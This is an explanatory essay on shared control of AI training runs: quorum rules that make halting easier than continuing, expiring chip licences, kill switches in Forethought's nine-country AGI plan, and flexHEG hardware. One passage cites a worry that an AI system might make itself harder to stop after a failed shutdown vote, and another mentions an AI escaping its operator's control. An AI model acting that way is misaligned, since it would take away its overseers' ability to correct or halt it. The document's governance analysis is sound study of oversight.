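# Asymmetric quorums that make halting AI training easier than continuing it

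## How a quorum can make stopping a training run easier than continuing it

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If several governments jointly own or oversee a run, they need a rule for who may stop it. A quorum is the number of governments that must agree for a decision to count. Under a symmetric rule, continuing the run and halting it require the same number, such as five of nine. Under an asymmetric rule, one government or a small minority can halt the run, but continuing or restarting it takes broad agreement. The appeal of this rule is that training a dangerous model may be a much worse mistake than pausing unnecessarily, which wastes time and money, because the model may be impossible to take back once it is trained.

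No group of governments appears to control an AI training run this way today, although missile crews, sanctions diplomats and blockchain developers have all used related ideas. Computer scientists use the term "asymmetric quorum systems" differently. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) applies it to networks in which each participant chooses whom to trust, as does *Symmetry all the way down* (2026).

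### One run in several countries

Traditionally, all the chips in a training run sit in one place, connected by very fast cables. *PowerScale* (2026) uses the term geo-distributed training for the alternative, in which data centres in different cities, states or continents train a single model together. Engineers can give each site part of the model, which requires constant heavy traffic between sites, or a complete copy of the model and part of the data, which requires only occasional exchanges of results. According to *PowerScale*, Microsoft splits the model itself. The company has linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, describes in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

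Some training runs also cross national borders, at a much smaller scale. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Each site trained a copy of the current model for a hundred steps on its own share of the data, then sent the change in the weights to a central server. The server averaged the changes, giving more influence to sites that had processed more text, and every site began the next round from the updated model. The final model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model the team trained at a single site.

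Sites could also drop out without ending the run. Jobs on public supercomputers end when their time slots end, so Palanciyan and colleagues built a system that treated having no sites, one site or all sites at work as normal. In a three-site run of just under 24 hours, sites left four times. Each time, the server took back the missing site's data and made it available again. Snellius continued alone after Frontier and LUMI left.

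Training that continues when a site drops out is convenient for researchers but a problem for a government that wants a veto. If the government switches off the machines on its own soil, the other sites keep training, and each has a full copy of the model. To stop the whole run, a government must control something that every site depends on, such as the central server (which somebody could replace), the chips' permission to operate, or the key to the weights.

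### Votes, switches and key shares

A government or institution with such a hold is a custodian. It may have a vote on a governing board, in which case its decision takes effect only if the people operating the machines carry it out. It may have a physical switch that cuts the power or the network at a site. Or it may have a cryptographic key that is needed to run the chips or read the weights.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) combines all of these. It proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine custodians would be the founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

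An m-of-n rule requires m of the n custodians to agree before something happens. On a board, this is ordinary voting. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to apply such a rule to a cryptographic key. He started from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, because there are 462 groups of five and each must face at least one lock it cannot open. Nine custodians with a threshold of five would need 126 locks and 70 keys each, which is still impractical.

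Shamir's scheme uses points on a curve instead of padlocks. If any two custodians should be able to recover a secret number, say 5, each receives a key share, which is one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5. On the line y = 5 + 3x, the shares could be (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two custodians can redraw the line from their points and read off the 5, but one custodian alone can't, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree. It takes k points to fix a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a polynomial of degree four gives a threshold of five. Shamir did the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone who has only k − 1 points. With a five-of-nine rule, the custodians can lose four shares and still recover the secret,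 and a thief with four shares learns nothing about it.

Once enough custodians have combined their key shares, some machine contains the whole key, and a custodian who has second thoughts cannot withdraw its share. Shamir's example was a machine that signs company cheques when any three executives insert their cards. It destroys the key after each signature, so the next cheque needs three cards again. Key shares therefore work well for controlling whether a training run starts or restarts, but they control whether it continues only if the run repeatedly needs fresh permission. The simplest way to arrange that is for custodians to sign a series of short-lived permissions, each custodian using its own key, while the chips check that there are enough valid signatures.

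### What happens when nobody acts

Designs for shared control differ most in their default. In the simplest design, the run continues until the machines receive a stop order, so custodians who say nothing are counted as consenting. The custodians can set the halt threshold, the number of them needed to stop the run, to any number, including one, and they can set a separate threshold for restarting it.

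A stop order works only if it reaches every site and somebody or something there obeys it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejected this approach for chips, arguing that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to hardware that is shielded and offline in an unknown place. Someone could also forge the order. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, warns that if a system obeys anyone who plausibly asks, an impostor can take it over as easily as an authorised person can stop it.

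An expiring licence makes stopping the default. The licence is a time-limited signed permission, and when it runs out the chips stop unless enough custodians have signed the next one. Petrie proposes building the check into the chips and suggests that several independent parties share control of the signing keys. Custodians halt the run by withholding their signatures, though it continues until the current licence expires. No message has to reach the chips, so cutting the cables to the outside world does not keep them running. Because a missing signature counts as a refusal, a custodian whose office has lost its connection has the same effect as one that objects. Perez points out that a licence's value depends on the decision to renew it, and so on who decides and what evidence they have.

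Under a third design, a training run stays active or halted until m custodians vote to change its state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version of this design for the rules that AI chips would enforce, which can be changed only when all the approving states, or k of n of them, sign new ones. With a single value of m, halting a training run is as hard as resuming it. If six of nine custodians must vote for any change, any four can block a vote to halt a dangerous run as easily as a vote to resume a halted one. Asymmetry requires two values of m, a low one for halting and a high one for resuming.

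These designs can also overlap. In the basic version of the chip proposal, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and a smaller fraction of the approvers, perhaps a majority, can extend the existing set. This is meant to keep one government from holding everyone else's chips hostage by refusing to sign. The paper also presents the case for giving every approver a veto instead, which is that AI development would then need the consent of all the major parties, and this may be fair because the consequences could be global.

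### The arithmetic of refusal

With expiring licences, nobody can choose the halt threshold freely, because it follows from the continue threshold. Let n be the number of custodians and c the continue threshold, the number who must sign for training to go on. Suppose that r of them refuse. Then n − r remain who can sign, and the licence lapses only if n − r is less than c. That means r must be greater than n − c, and the smallest whole number that meets the condition is n − c + 1. This is the halt threshold h, so:

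h = n − c + 1, or equally, h + c = n + 1.

It is easy to be out by one here. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* puts the number of votes that can block a k-of-n decision at n − k, but if n − k refuse, k are left, and k is enough to pass it. For nine custodians the two thresholds always add up to ten:

| Signatures that renew the licence (c) | Refusals that halt the run (h) | Difference (c − h) |
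|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 |

With nine custodians, a five-signature rule is symmetric, because five signatures renew the run and five refusals stop it. Each further signature required for renewal reduces by one the number of refusals needed to stop the run. If the rule required fewer than five signatures, continuing would be easier than stopping. With four of nine, for example, four custodians could keep the run going, while stopping it would take six refusals. With an even number of custodians, the two thresholds can't be equal, because they add up to one more than the number of custodians, which is odd. In the last row of the table, where all nine must sign, every custodian has a veto. Shamir saw the attraction of mutual consent among people who distrust one another, but he warned that individual vetoes can paralyse a group. He recommended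 choosing the numbers so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block.

Suppose any one of nine custodians can stop the run, but six must agree to continue it. Licence signatures alone can't implement this rule. If renewing the licence takes six signatures and one custodian refuses, the other eight can still renew it. The number of signatures needed to renew and the number of refusals needed to block renewal always add up to ten, so one custodian can block renewal only if all nine must sign. The rule therefore needs a separate stopping power, such as a switch or a signed stop order, that each custodian can use alone and that overrides a valid licence. Forethought's proposal has similar elements. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches at the data centres, while decrypting the model's weights would take two thirds of the members,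 or six.

With a six-of-nine licence and a separate stop switch, training can continue while three custodians are offline or between governments, because a single custodian can halt it only by a deliberate act. Under nine-of-nine, any missing signature stops the run, whatever the reason, and one holdout can keep it stopped for good. But the switch is a form of stop order, so it fails if somebody blocks the signal. A lone custodian then can't stop the run, and halting it takes four refusals to sign the licence.

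The custodians would also have to settle how such a stop ends. If six of them can restart the run a minute after one has halted it, the objector has gained only a minute. If the halt instead lasts until six vote to resume, the objector has real power, but nothing so far prevents it from halting the run again as soon as the vote is over. If it can do this without limit, continuing the run effectively requires unanimity. A workable version probably needs to restrict repeat use, for example by imposing a waiting period or requiring new evidence.

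### Running time and the state that owns the building

Making a run easy to stop reduces its availability, the fraction of time in which it can proceed. Some stops will be false halts, which result from error, silence or bad faith rather than a good reason to stop. A low halt threshold makes false halts more frequent, and a high threshold for resuming makes each one last longer. A symmetric rule should produce fewer and shorter false halts, but it is more exposed to missed halts, in which the custodians fail to stop a run that they had good reason to stop. Whether the asymmetry is worthwhile depends on how much running time is lost to it, which depends on how often custodians fall silent or misjudge and how quickly the others can resume the run.

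The other test is resistance to a seizing host, a state that takes physical control of the data centre on its soil and tries to continue training against the others' will. In the project Forethought describes, half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the kill switches and divided weights are a safeguard in case the United States takes full control of those data centres after the project has created AGI. A rule resists a seizing host to the extent that the remaining custodians can still halt the run, or keep it halted, once the host controls the building. A low halt threshold reduces the number of votes needed to stop the run, but a government that holds the data centre by force may ignore the vote, so it is an open question whether an asymmetric rule resists seizure any better than a symmetric one.

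### What existing law provides

Existing law provides little basis for such a quorum. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments as of October 2026, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He found binding requirements to stop something in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Of these, only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others apply to a service or to someone's right to use it. No instrument in force covers the chips or the power supply, where an expiring licence or a physical switch would operate. A Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

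Korea has something like a low halt threshold. The head of any central government agency there can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated institution supports it. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Congress has not passed the bill, and it sets no conditions for restarting.

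None of the forty instruments fully explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve while the system is down, or when it may run again. A case from June 2026, involving finished models rather than training, illustrates what can happen without such rules. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company, which could not sort its users by nationality, withdrew both from everyone. Global access to the public model returned on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited and the government had checked the fix. No statute specified who had to agree before the models could return, although one department's order had been enough to remove them.

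## A nine-country AI project in which every founding member has a kill switch

The philosopher William MacAskill published the nine-member plan in January 2026 through Forethought, a research organisation. The member countries would stop training frontier models, the most advanced ones, outside the joint project. MacAskill based the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

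The five English-speaking founders belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance that already shares secret intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he presumed that the United States would refuse to include it. He left Taiwan out because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Both could become ordinary members.

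### Votes in proportion to money

Members would pay for the project and vote in proportion to their stakes. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. A further 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy too, but only countries would vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of nine. MacAskill's examples of major decisions are choosing the values and rules that the AI should follow, releasing model weights, and deploying a model. The aim, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a small number of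 decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

Intelsat worked in a similar way. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Intelsat had nothing resembling a kill switch, and Forethought left open how a joint AGI project could enforce its agreements once one member gained a decisive advantage over the rest.

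### What the switches and the split weights are for

MacAskill proposes to solve that problem by giving the data centres kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". He would also divide the encrypted weights among the founders "if technically feasible", and suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one way to do it.

Both measures guard against a US takeover of the data centres. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why MacAskill takes this possibility so seriously. The first project to build AGI must decide whose instructions the system will ultimately follow, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then quickly leads to much more capable systems, whoever controls the board could have more power than all other governments combined. If several governments share control, the others can resist one that turns authoritarian.

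The switches are therefore a defence against a takeover, and MacAskill doesn't discuss using them to stop a training run that looks unsafe. The plan doesn't forbid this use or specify what would justify it. If Germany believed a half-trained model was becoming dangerous while the United States was keeping all its promises, Germany could presumably use its switch, but the other members would have no agreed standard for judging whether the halt was warranted.

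The switches also fit awkwardly with the rest of the plan. Forethought argues against giving each country one vote, because small countries would then have far more power per person than large ones. Giving every founder a kill switch creates the same imbalance. It also lets each founder interfere in the daily running of the project, which the voting rules otherwise leave to the United States.

### One to halt, six to decrypt

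"Leadership from all founding members" could mean that each member's leader can use a kill switch alone or that all nine must act together. Separate access is much more likely. The switches exist to restrain the United States, which could block their use by doing nothing if all nine had to act. MacAskill also gives a number wherever he wants joint consent, and he gives none here. The threshold for a halt is therefore probably one member, though a treaty would have to specify this.

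The project would also have to define what a switch does. If a member's switch stopped only the machines on its own soil, the other sites would keep training. To stop the whole run alone, a member would need a switch that reaches every data centre, including those in the United States. MacAskill doesn't specify whether a switch cuts the power or destroys the chips, and restarting would be much harder if the chips were destroyed. Whether a switch on American soil would still work after a seizure is a separate problem.

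The rule for the weights is clearer. Six of the nine founders must agree to decrypt them, so any four can prevent it. The Five Eyes countries have only five votes and would need at least one of the four chip-producing countries to agree. Those four could block decryption if they all refused.

If every member's key share counts equally, however, the United States has no veto over decryption, because six of the other eight members could combine their key shares without it. Releasing the weights also requires two thirds of the board's votes, which the United States could block with its 52%, but the encryption depends only on how many key shares are combined. To make the two rules match, the members could require an American share in every combination. That would give the United States, the country the others are guarding against, a permanent veto over access to the model, though it still could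 not decrypt the weights alone.

### Who can restart the machines

MacAskill writes that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and that he would accept AGI arriving sooner if its developers had more control over the process. He reasons that AI systems able to do research could do a great deal of safety work, so extra time is more useful once they exist.

Yet restarting is not on his list of major decisions. It is also missing from the longer list in the draft treaty appended to the note, which covers the choice of AI company, deployment, intellectual property, membership, enforcement and amendments. Both lists begin with "include", so they may be incomplete. But a simple majority decides everything that is not a major decision, and the United States holds a simple majority, so it could approve a restart alone if restarting is not major.

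So if Japan halted the run on Monday, the United States could vote on Tuesday to restart it, even if all eight other founders were opposed. Japan could then use its switch again, and the plan has no rule about whether the switch or the vote prevails. A halt by the United States would be much harder to reverse, because all the other shareholders together have at most 48% of the vote. Any of the nine founders can easily halt training, but only the United States, the country the switches are supposed to restrain, can easily restart it.

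One provision of the draft treaty could help. It would require AI development to follow a responsible scaling policy, the kind of document in which AI developers commit to certain safeguards before they build more capable models. A supermajority of votes would have to approve the policy, which could include conditions for restarting after a halt. Somebody would still have to judge whether the project had met those conditions, and if that were an ordinary decision, the United States would again make it.

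A simpler rule would require six of the nine founders to vote to resume training after any member halts it. To avoid endless deadlock, members could follow Intelsat's timetable and lower the number to five after 60 days. The split weights might enforce the six-member rule if a halt erased every readable copy of the model and left only encrypted ones. MacAskill does not propose this, and whether it would work depends on what the machines hold in readable form during training.

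### What the draft treaty leaves out

The draft treaty omits both safeguards, the kill switches and the split weights. It does place half of the computing power on US territory and half on that of "a Founding Member country or countries". It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but drops the summary's requirement that six founders agree.

| Action | MacAskill's summary | Draft treaty |
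|---|---|---|
| Halt the machines | Probably any one founder | Majority of votes, so the US alone |
| Restart the machines | Majority of votes, so the US alone | Majority of votes, so the US alone |
| Decrypt the weights | Six of nine founders | No rule |
| Deploy a model | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | Two thirds of votes |
| Amend the treaty | No rule | Two thirds of votes |

Under the treaty text, the other eight founders could not stop a run or block a major decision, even together. They hold 15% of the votes in total, and blocking a major decision takes just over a third. The United States could get the support it needed from later members and ignore the other founders.

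The United States might be able to amend the treaty without any support. Companies have no vote, so each stake that a company buys reduces the number of votes in play. If companies bought the whole 23% set aside for later members, or if nobody had bought any of it yet, 77 percentage points would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those, or 67.5%, which is slightly more than the two thirds needed for an amendment. MacAskill evidently didn't intend this, since he describes the United States as having 52% of the votes, and a careful draft could fix it by counting unsold and company-held shares in the total. The test of six founders would protect the allies from this problem, but it is missing from the text they would sign.

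Because of these omissions, the asymmetric rule exists only in the summary of the plan. The omissions may be oversights, since the treaty is a plain-English sketch in an appendix, and none of this shows that the idea is unworkable.

### The author's doubts and the readers' replies

MacAskill describes the note as work in progress from a line of research he doesn't plan to continue, and as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He tentatively thinks an international project would be feasible and desirable. But he worries that it would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, which could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous system, and that secrets could leak from more places if more governments were involved. A summary of a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, presents the project mainly as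 a safer alternative to a US-only one, not necessarily as the ideal path.

The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, prints the footnotes in full. In them, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote the note, because he now thinks it more likely that AI progress will be less explosive and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems behave as intended. He also writes of the kill switches, "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this."

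He therefore offers a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought that others were breaking the agreement. A single member could no longer halt training. It could only shrink the run, and only once, by giving up its own chips. If the United States owned half of the chips, all eight other members could destroy theirs and the American half would keep running. The threat might still deter a breach, because losing half of the machines would be a serious setback.

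The published replies hardly mention the kill switches. One newsletter reader asked whether the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, could host the project. Another reader objected elsewhere that the United States could win every ordinary vote and the Five Eyes every major one, and saw no reason for other countries to agree. The objection is correct about the United States but overstates the Five Eyes' share, since it takes all nine founders to reach 67%, and under the summary's rule the five would also be one founder short.

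An earlier exchange, in the comments on a forum posting of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, deals more directly with splitting the weights. A reader argued that a shared project could hardly keep its technology from spreading, and that this alone might be reason enough to reject the project. The reply suggested limiting membership, demanding strong security and distributing encrypted chunks of the weights among the founders. Dividing the weights would protect the project from theft as well as from the United States, because a spy who stole from one member would get only one part.

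### Whether a US government would accept the switches

The best argument for the United States accepting the switches is that it wants the other members to give up any chance of building a rival AGI, and they are unlikely to do so on trust. Under the draft treaty, they could not train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetical operations without the project's approval, and they would depend on machines mostly under American influence. The switches would give them some insurance, while leaving the United States with 52% of the votes, the daily management and half of the data centres.

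The United States would also gain some protection, because its leaders would have access to the switches abroad, where half of the project's computing power would be. The switches, which MacAskill presents as a check on the United States, would work equally well against a government in Tokyo or Berlin that seized its local site.

The allies have some bargaining power, too. Forethought points out that the United States depends on other countries for AI much more than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-making machines that nobody can currently replace. MacAskill lists threats the allies could make, such as withholding chips and equipment or supplying China instead. He concedes that many of these look unlikely today, but expects them to become more credible if governments start to believe AGI is close.

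Built-in switches could also fill a practical gap. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent cases, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. A switch designed into the building and recognised by law would be an improvement for the US government too. President Trump appears to like the general idea. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI systems that "we always have something to stop them".

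One argument against the design is that a US president who wants a kill switch may still object to eight other governments having one. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The United States would pay $520 billion of that and the average other founder about $19 billion, but any founder could stop the run. A member could do so over a trade dispute or because a rival power had bullied its government. A rival could also steal a member's access codes and stop the run itself. A longer halt would give competitors outside the project more time to catch up.

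Washington also needs a shared switch less than its allies do. The Commerce Department needed no foreign government's consent for its June 2026 order, which kept two models offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Putting half of the data centres abroad would be another concern, since Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may target such sites to harm a rival.

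Current US policy points the same way. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global framework for governing AI (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would keep racing for undisputed leadership (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Helberg did favour partnerships among free-market economies, and all nine founders fit that description, so a small club might be more acceptable to Washington than a UN body. But this project would also give foreign governments a veto over American data centres, which goes far beyond a partnership.

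Even the allies may not be asking for a kill switch. The British government rejected calls for one in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes in its headline the argument that American systems would overwhelm Britain anyway. That argument is a good reason to doubt a switch that works only in Britain, but it also supports MacAskill's version, which would give Britain a switch for the machines in America.

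A less demanding alternative is international investment in AI development within rules set by a government. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that this would be more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI is near. For now, MacAskill's own guess that the United States would refuse the switches looks right. Because there is no restart rule, Washington could simply vote to resume, which makes the switches easier for it to accept but less valuable to everyone else. If the allies insisted on six votes to resume, they would get a real power to halt, but Washington would have a stronger reason to refuse.

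## AI chips that stop unless several governments keep signing

A kill switch at a data centre works only if it is installed and still connected. Several researchers have instead proposed chips that need continued approval from governments, so that a training run stops when too few governments sign.

The idea of sharing control over a running AI system is older than these designs. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, called it "shareable execution control". They suggested that shutting down some systems might require all overseers to agree, while any one overseer could shut down others. They compared shared control to a hiring committee, which typically rejects a candidate if one member is strongly enough opposed.

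Critch and Krueger also noticed that voting on a shutdown can be dangerous. A committee member who suspects that an AI system is dangerous may be reluctant to propose turning it off, because if the others vote no and the system finds out, it may make itself harder to stop. Letting any one member halt the system avoids this problem because no vote is needed. But they worried that overseers might shut a shared system down so often that it would no longer be worth sharing. They also wanted shutdown access to be revocable in cases of suspected abuse, which is hard to combine with a one-member halt because a majority could revoke an objector's access just when the objector needed it.

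By 2024, proposals for governing AI through computing power included votes and vetoes over the largest training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one version, in which a run begins only once every required party has signed for it. This veto keeps one reckless developer from imposing a risk on everyone, but it also lets any one party block an advance that all the others want. Because the veto covers only the start of a run, a government that grows worried later cannot use it to stop the run.

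### How a signature becomes running time

Petrie's embedded off-switch is a detailed design for a chip that needs continuing permission. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would be spread across each chip. Every block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Permission works like prepaid credit:

1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes this number to the authoriser.
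2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key. The result is a licence for that block.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

Each licence works for only one number, so an owner can't reuse an old one. Taking a chip apart doesn't help a forger either, because the public key can check signatures but not make them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip. To run a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

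According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a chip's owner ultimately controls what information reaches it, and so could block an order to stop. Blocking a licence to keep running would only stop the owner's own chips.

The allowance is a number of operations, so a chip that sits idle does not use it up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers a related design, warns that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up running time, and suggests requiring usage reports. Without a check of this kind, a training run could continue for a while after the governments had stopped signing.

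The allowance also starts from zero whenever the chip is switched on. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so people have time to repair a broken connection or bring the licences in on a storage device. That margin would not help after a power cut, because the chips would need new signatures before they could restart.

The number of licences is a bigger problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That makes two billion licences a day, or twelve billion signatures if six governments must sign each one. Only computers could sign that many, and a government's signing server would presumably keep approving the run until an official turned it off. A government that was paying no attention would therefore be consenting, just as it would under a stop order. The governments could restore the intended default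 by making each server's authority expire every week, say, unless an official renewed it by hand.

Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser open. He recommends a quorum mainly to protect against theft of the signing key, and lists approval by several parties as future work. One obstacle is changing the membership, because the public keys are part of the circuit and nobody can change them after manufacture. If each of nine governments had its own key on the chip, a tenth could never join, and a government that left would keep its vote for the life of the chip. The governments could instead hold shares of a single private key and issue new shares when the membership changed, provided they destroyed the old ones.

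### Rules with an expiry date

A more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could report on the chip's work or block any work that breaks a set of rules. A rule might cap the computation used to train any one model, or require regular tests during training and stop it if the model fails. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned a three-part report on the idea. Onni Aarne and James Petrie wrote the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

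The guarantee processor could also require an operating licence that expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the licence might need signatures from one, a majority or all of a group of governments. With nine governments, requiring only one signature would stop the chips only if all nine refused to sign.

Aarne and Petrie see a use for both extremes. The one-signature version protects chip owners against political abuse, because nobody can shut down an owner's chips unless every government in the group agrees. The version that needs every signature is a mutual veto, which would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' computing power. They don't expect states to use it regularly. Its purpose would be to give countries falling behind in AI leverage to get the leader to slow down or share its technology.

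The chips need licences to run at all, and a separate set of rules determines what they may run. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic procedure in which custodians, probably a small number of major states or blocs, control these rules. Every custodian must sign a new version, which expires after about three months unless a majority of them extends it.

Unanimity makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. Expiry forces owners to install new versions, because otherwise an owner who disliked a new restriction could keep the old version forever. The extension keeps the chips running when the approvers can't agree on a new version.

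*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a simple procedure for verifying software updates. The guarantee processor computes a digital fingerprint of the new software and tests each signature against it. It ignores duplicates and unknown signers, and accepts the update once enough different approvers have signed.

Choosing how long each version lasts is harder. If versions last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months, but shorter lifetimes mean more work for everyone. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the earliest versions, in which people are likely to find bugs. Sealed data centres could receive frequent renewals through a data diode, which is a one-way link.

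With nine approvers, changing the rules takes all nine signatures, but extending them takes only five, and five refusals make them lapse. Every government can therefore veto new rules, but the basic procedure for keeping the chips on is symmetric.

### How two blocs could squeeze a third

The approvers could choose how many signatures an extension requires. The simplest choice is one, so that any approver could extend the current rules. No government could then coerce the others by withholding its signature, but one could cheat. Suppose all the approvers adopt stricter rules after learning of a new risk. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its own data centres, because the chips there could not detect that a stricter version existed.

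Aarne and Petrie consider having the chips report which version they are running, but a government could claim to have lost some chips in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and reject conflicting versions. Without something like this, suspicions would be hard to settle. A government can prove that it signed an update by producing the signature, but proving that it never signed one would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key.

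Requiring a majority prevents an approver from cheating alone, but creates a different problem when there are few approvers. With three blocs, a majority is two, so any two can let the rules lapse by refusing to extend them, and can use that threat to make demands of the third.

| Blocs (of three) needed to extend the rules | Refusals that make the rules lapse | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | One bloc secretly keeps the old rules |
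| 2 | 2 | Two blocs squeeze the third |
| 3 | 1 | One bloc holds up the other two |

Carrying out the threat would also hurt the two blocs, because a lapse locks everyone's chips. The threat is more credible if they depend less on AI than the third bloc does. They might also sign an extension, load it only in their own data centres and refuse the third bloc a copy, so that only the third bloc's chips stopped. With nine custodians, five would have to act together to apply this kind of pressure, which should make it harder to organise.

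### Voting, and a fallback when the rules lapse

Governments could also give up the veto over new rules and decide them by an m-of-n vote. Different states could have different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think that even some multinational companies might have the leverage to negotiate for a vote. But a large enough group could then write rules against a single country, such as slowing down a type of chip that only that country uses or forcing a leading AI developer to share its technology.

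Major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block any change, which would bring back the veto. The argument for voting is that a large majority should sometimes be able to restrain one state, especially one that is becoming too powerful. States might accept this if they were unsure which of them would be restrained.

A fallback ruleset would make it less disruptive when the chips' rules expire. The chips would return to a restrictive set of rules that nobody can revoke, rather than locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare these rules to a bill of rights. The fallback might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, along with particular tasks that governments had signed as safe, such as running an approved model or a common scientific simulation. Petrie and colleagues point out that most chips for running finished models could then operate under the fallback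 all the time, so only developers would need a licence.

This would make halting a training run much less disruptive, because the governments could stop it without cutting off everyone who uses existing models. They would have less reason to hesitate over a halt, and a government would have less leverage if it threatened to withhold its signature. Aarne and Petrie think a good fallback could make the majority extension unnecessary.

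The governments would have to get the fallback right the first time, because nobody can force owners to update it and any loophole would be permanent. Dangerous training might continue under a generous fallback, while a very strict one would be barely better than locking the chips completely. Ansari describes a simpler scheme from the research organisation RAND, under which chips with an expired licence run at 1% of their normal performance, so a day's training would take a hundred days.

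### The case for giving everyone a veto

Most of these arrangements treat one government's power to stop the chips as a flaw. Under the heading "Embracing Veto Power", Aarne and Petrie consider keeping that power because AI development might threaten humanity's existence. A majority could not extend the chips' permission to run, so any approver could halt development by doing nothing.

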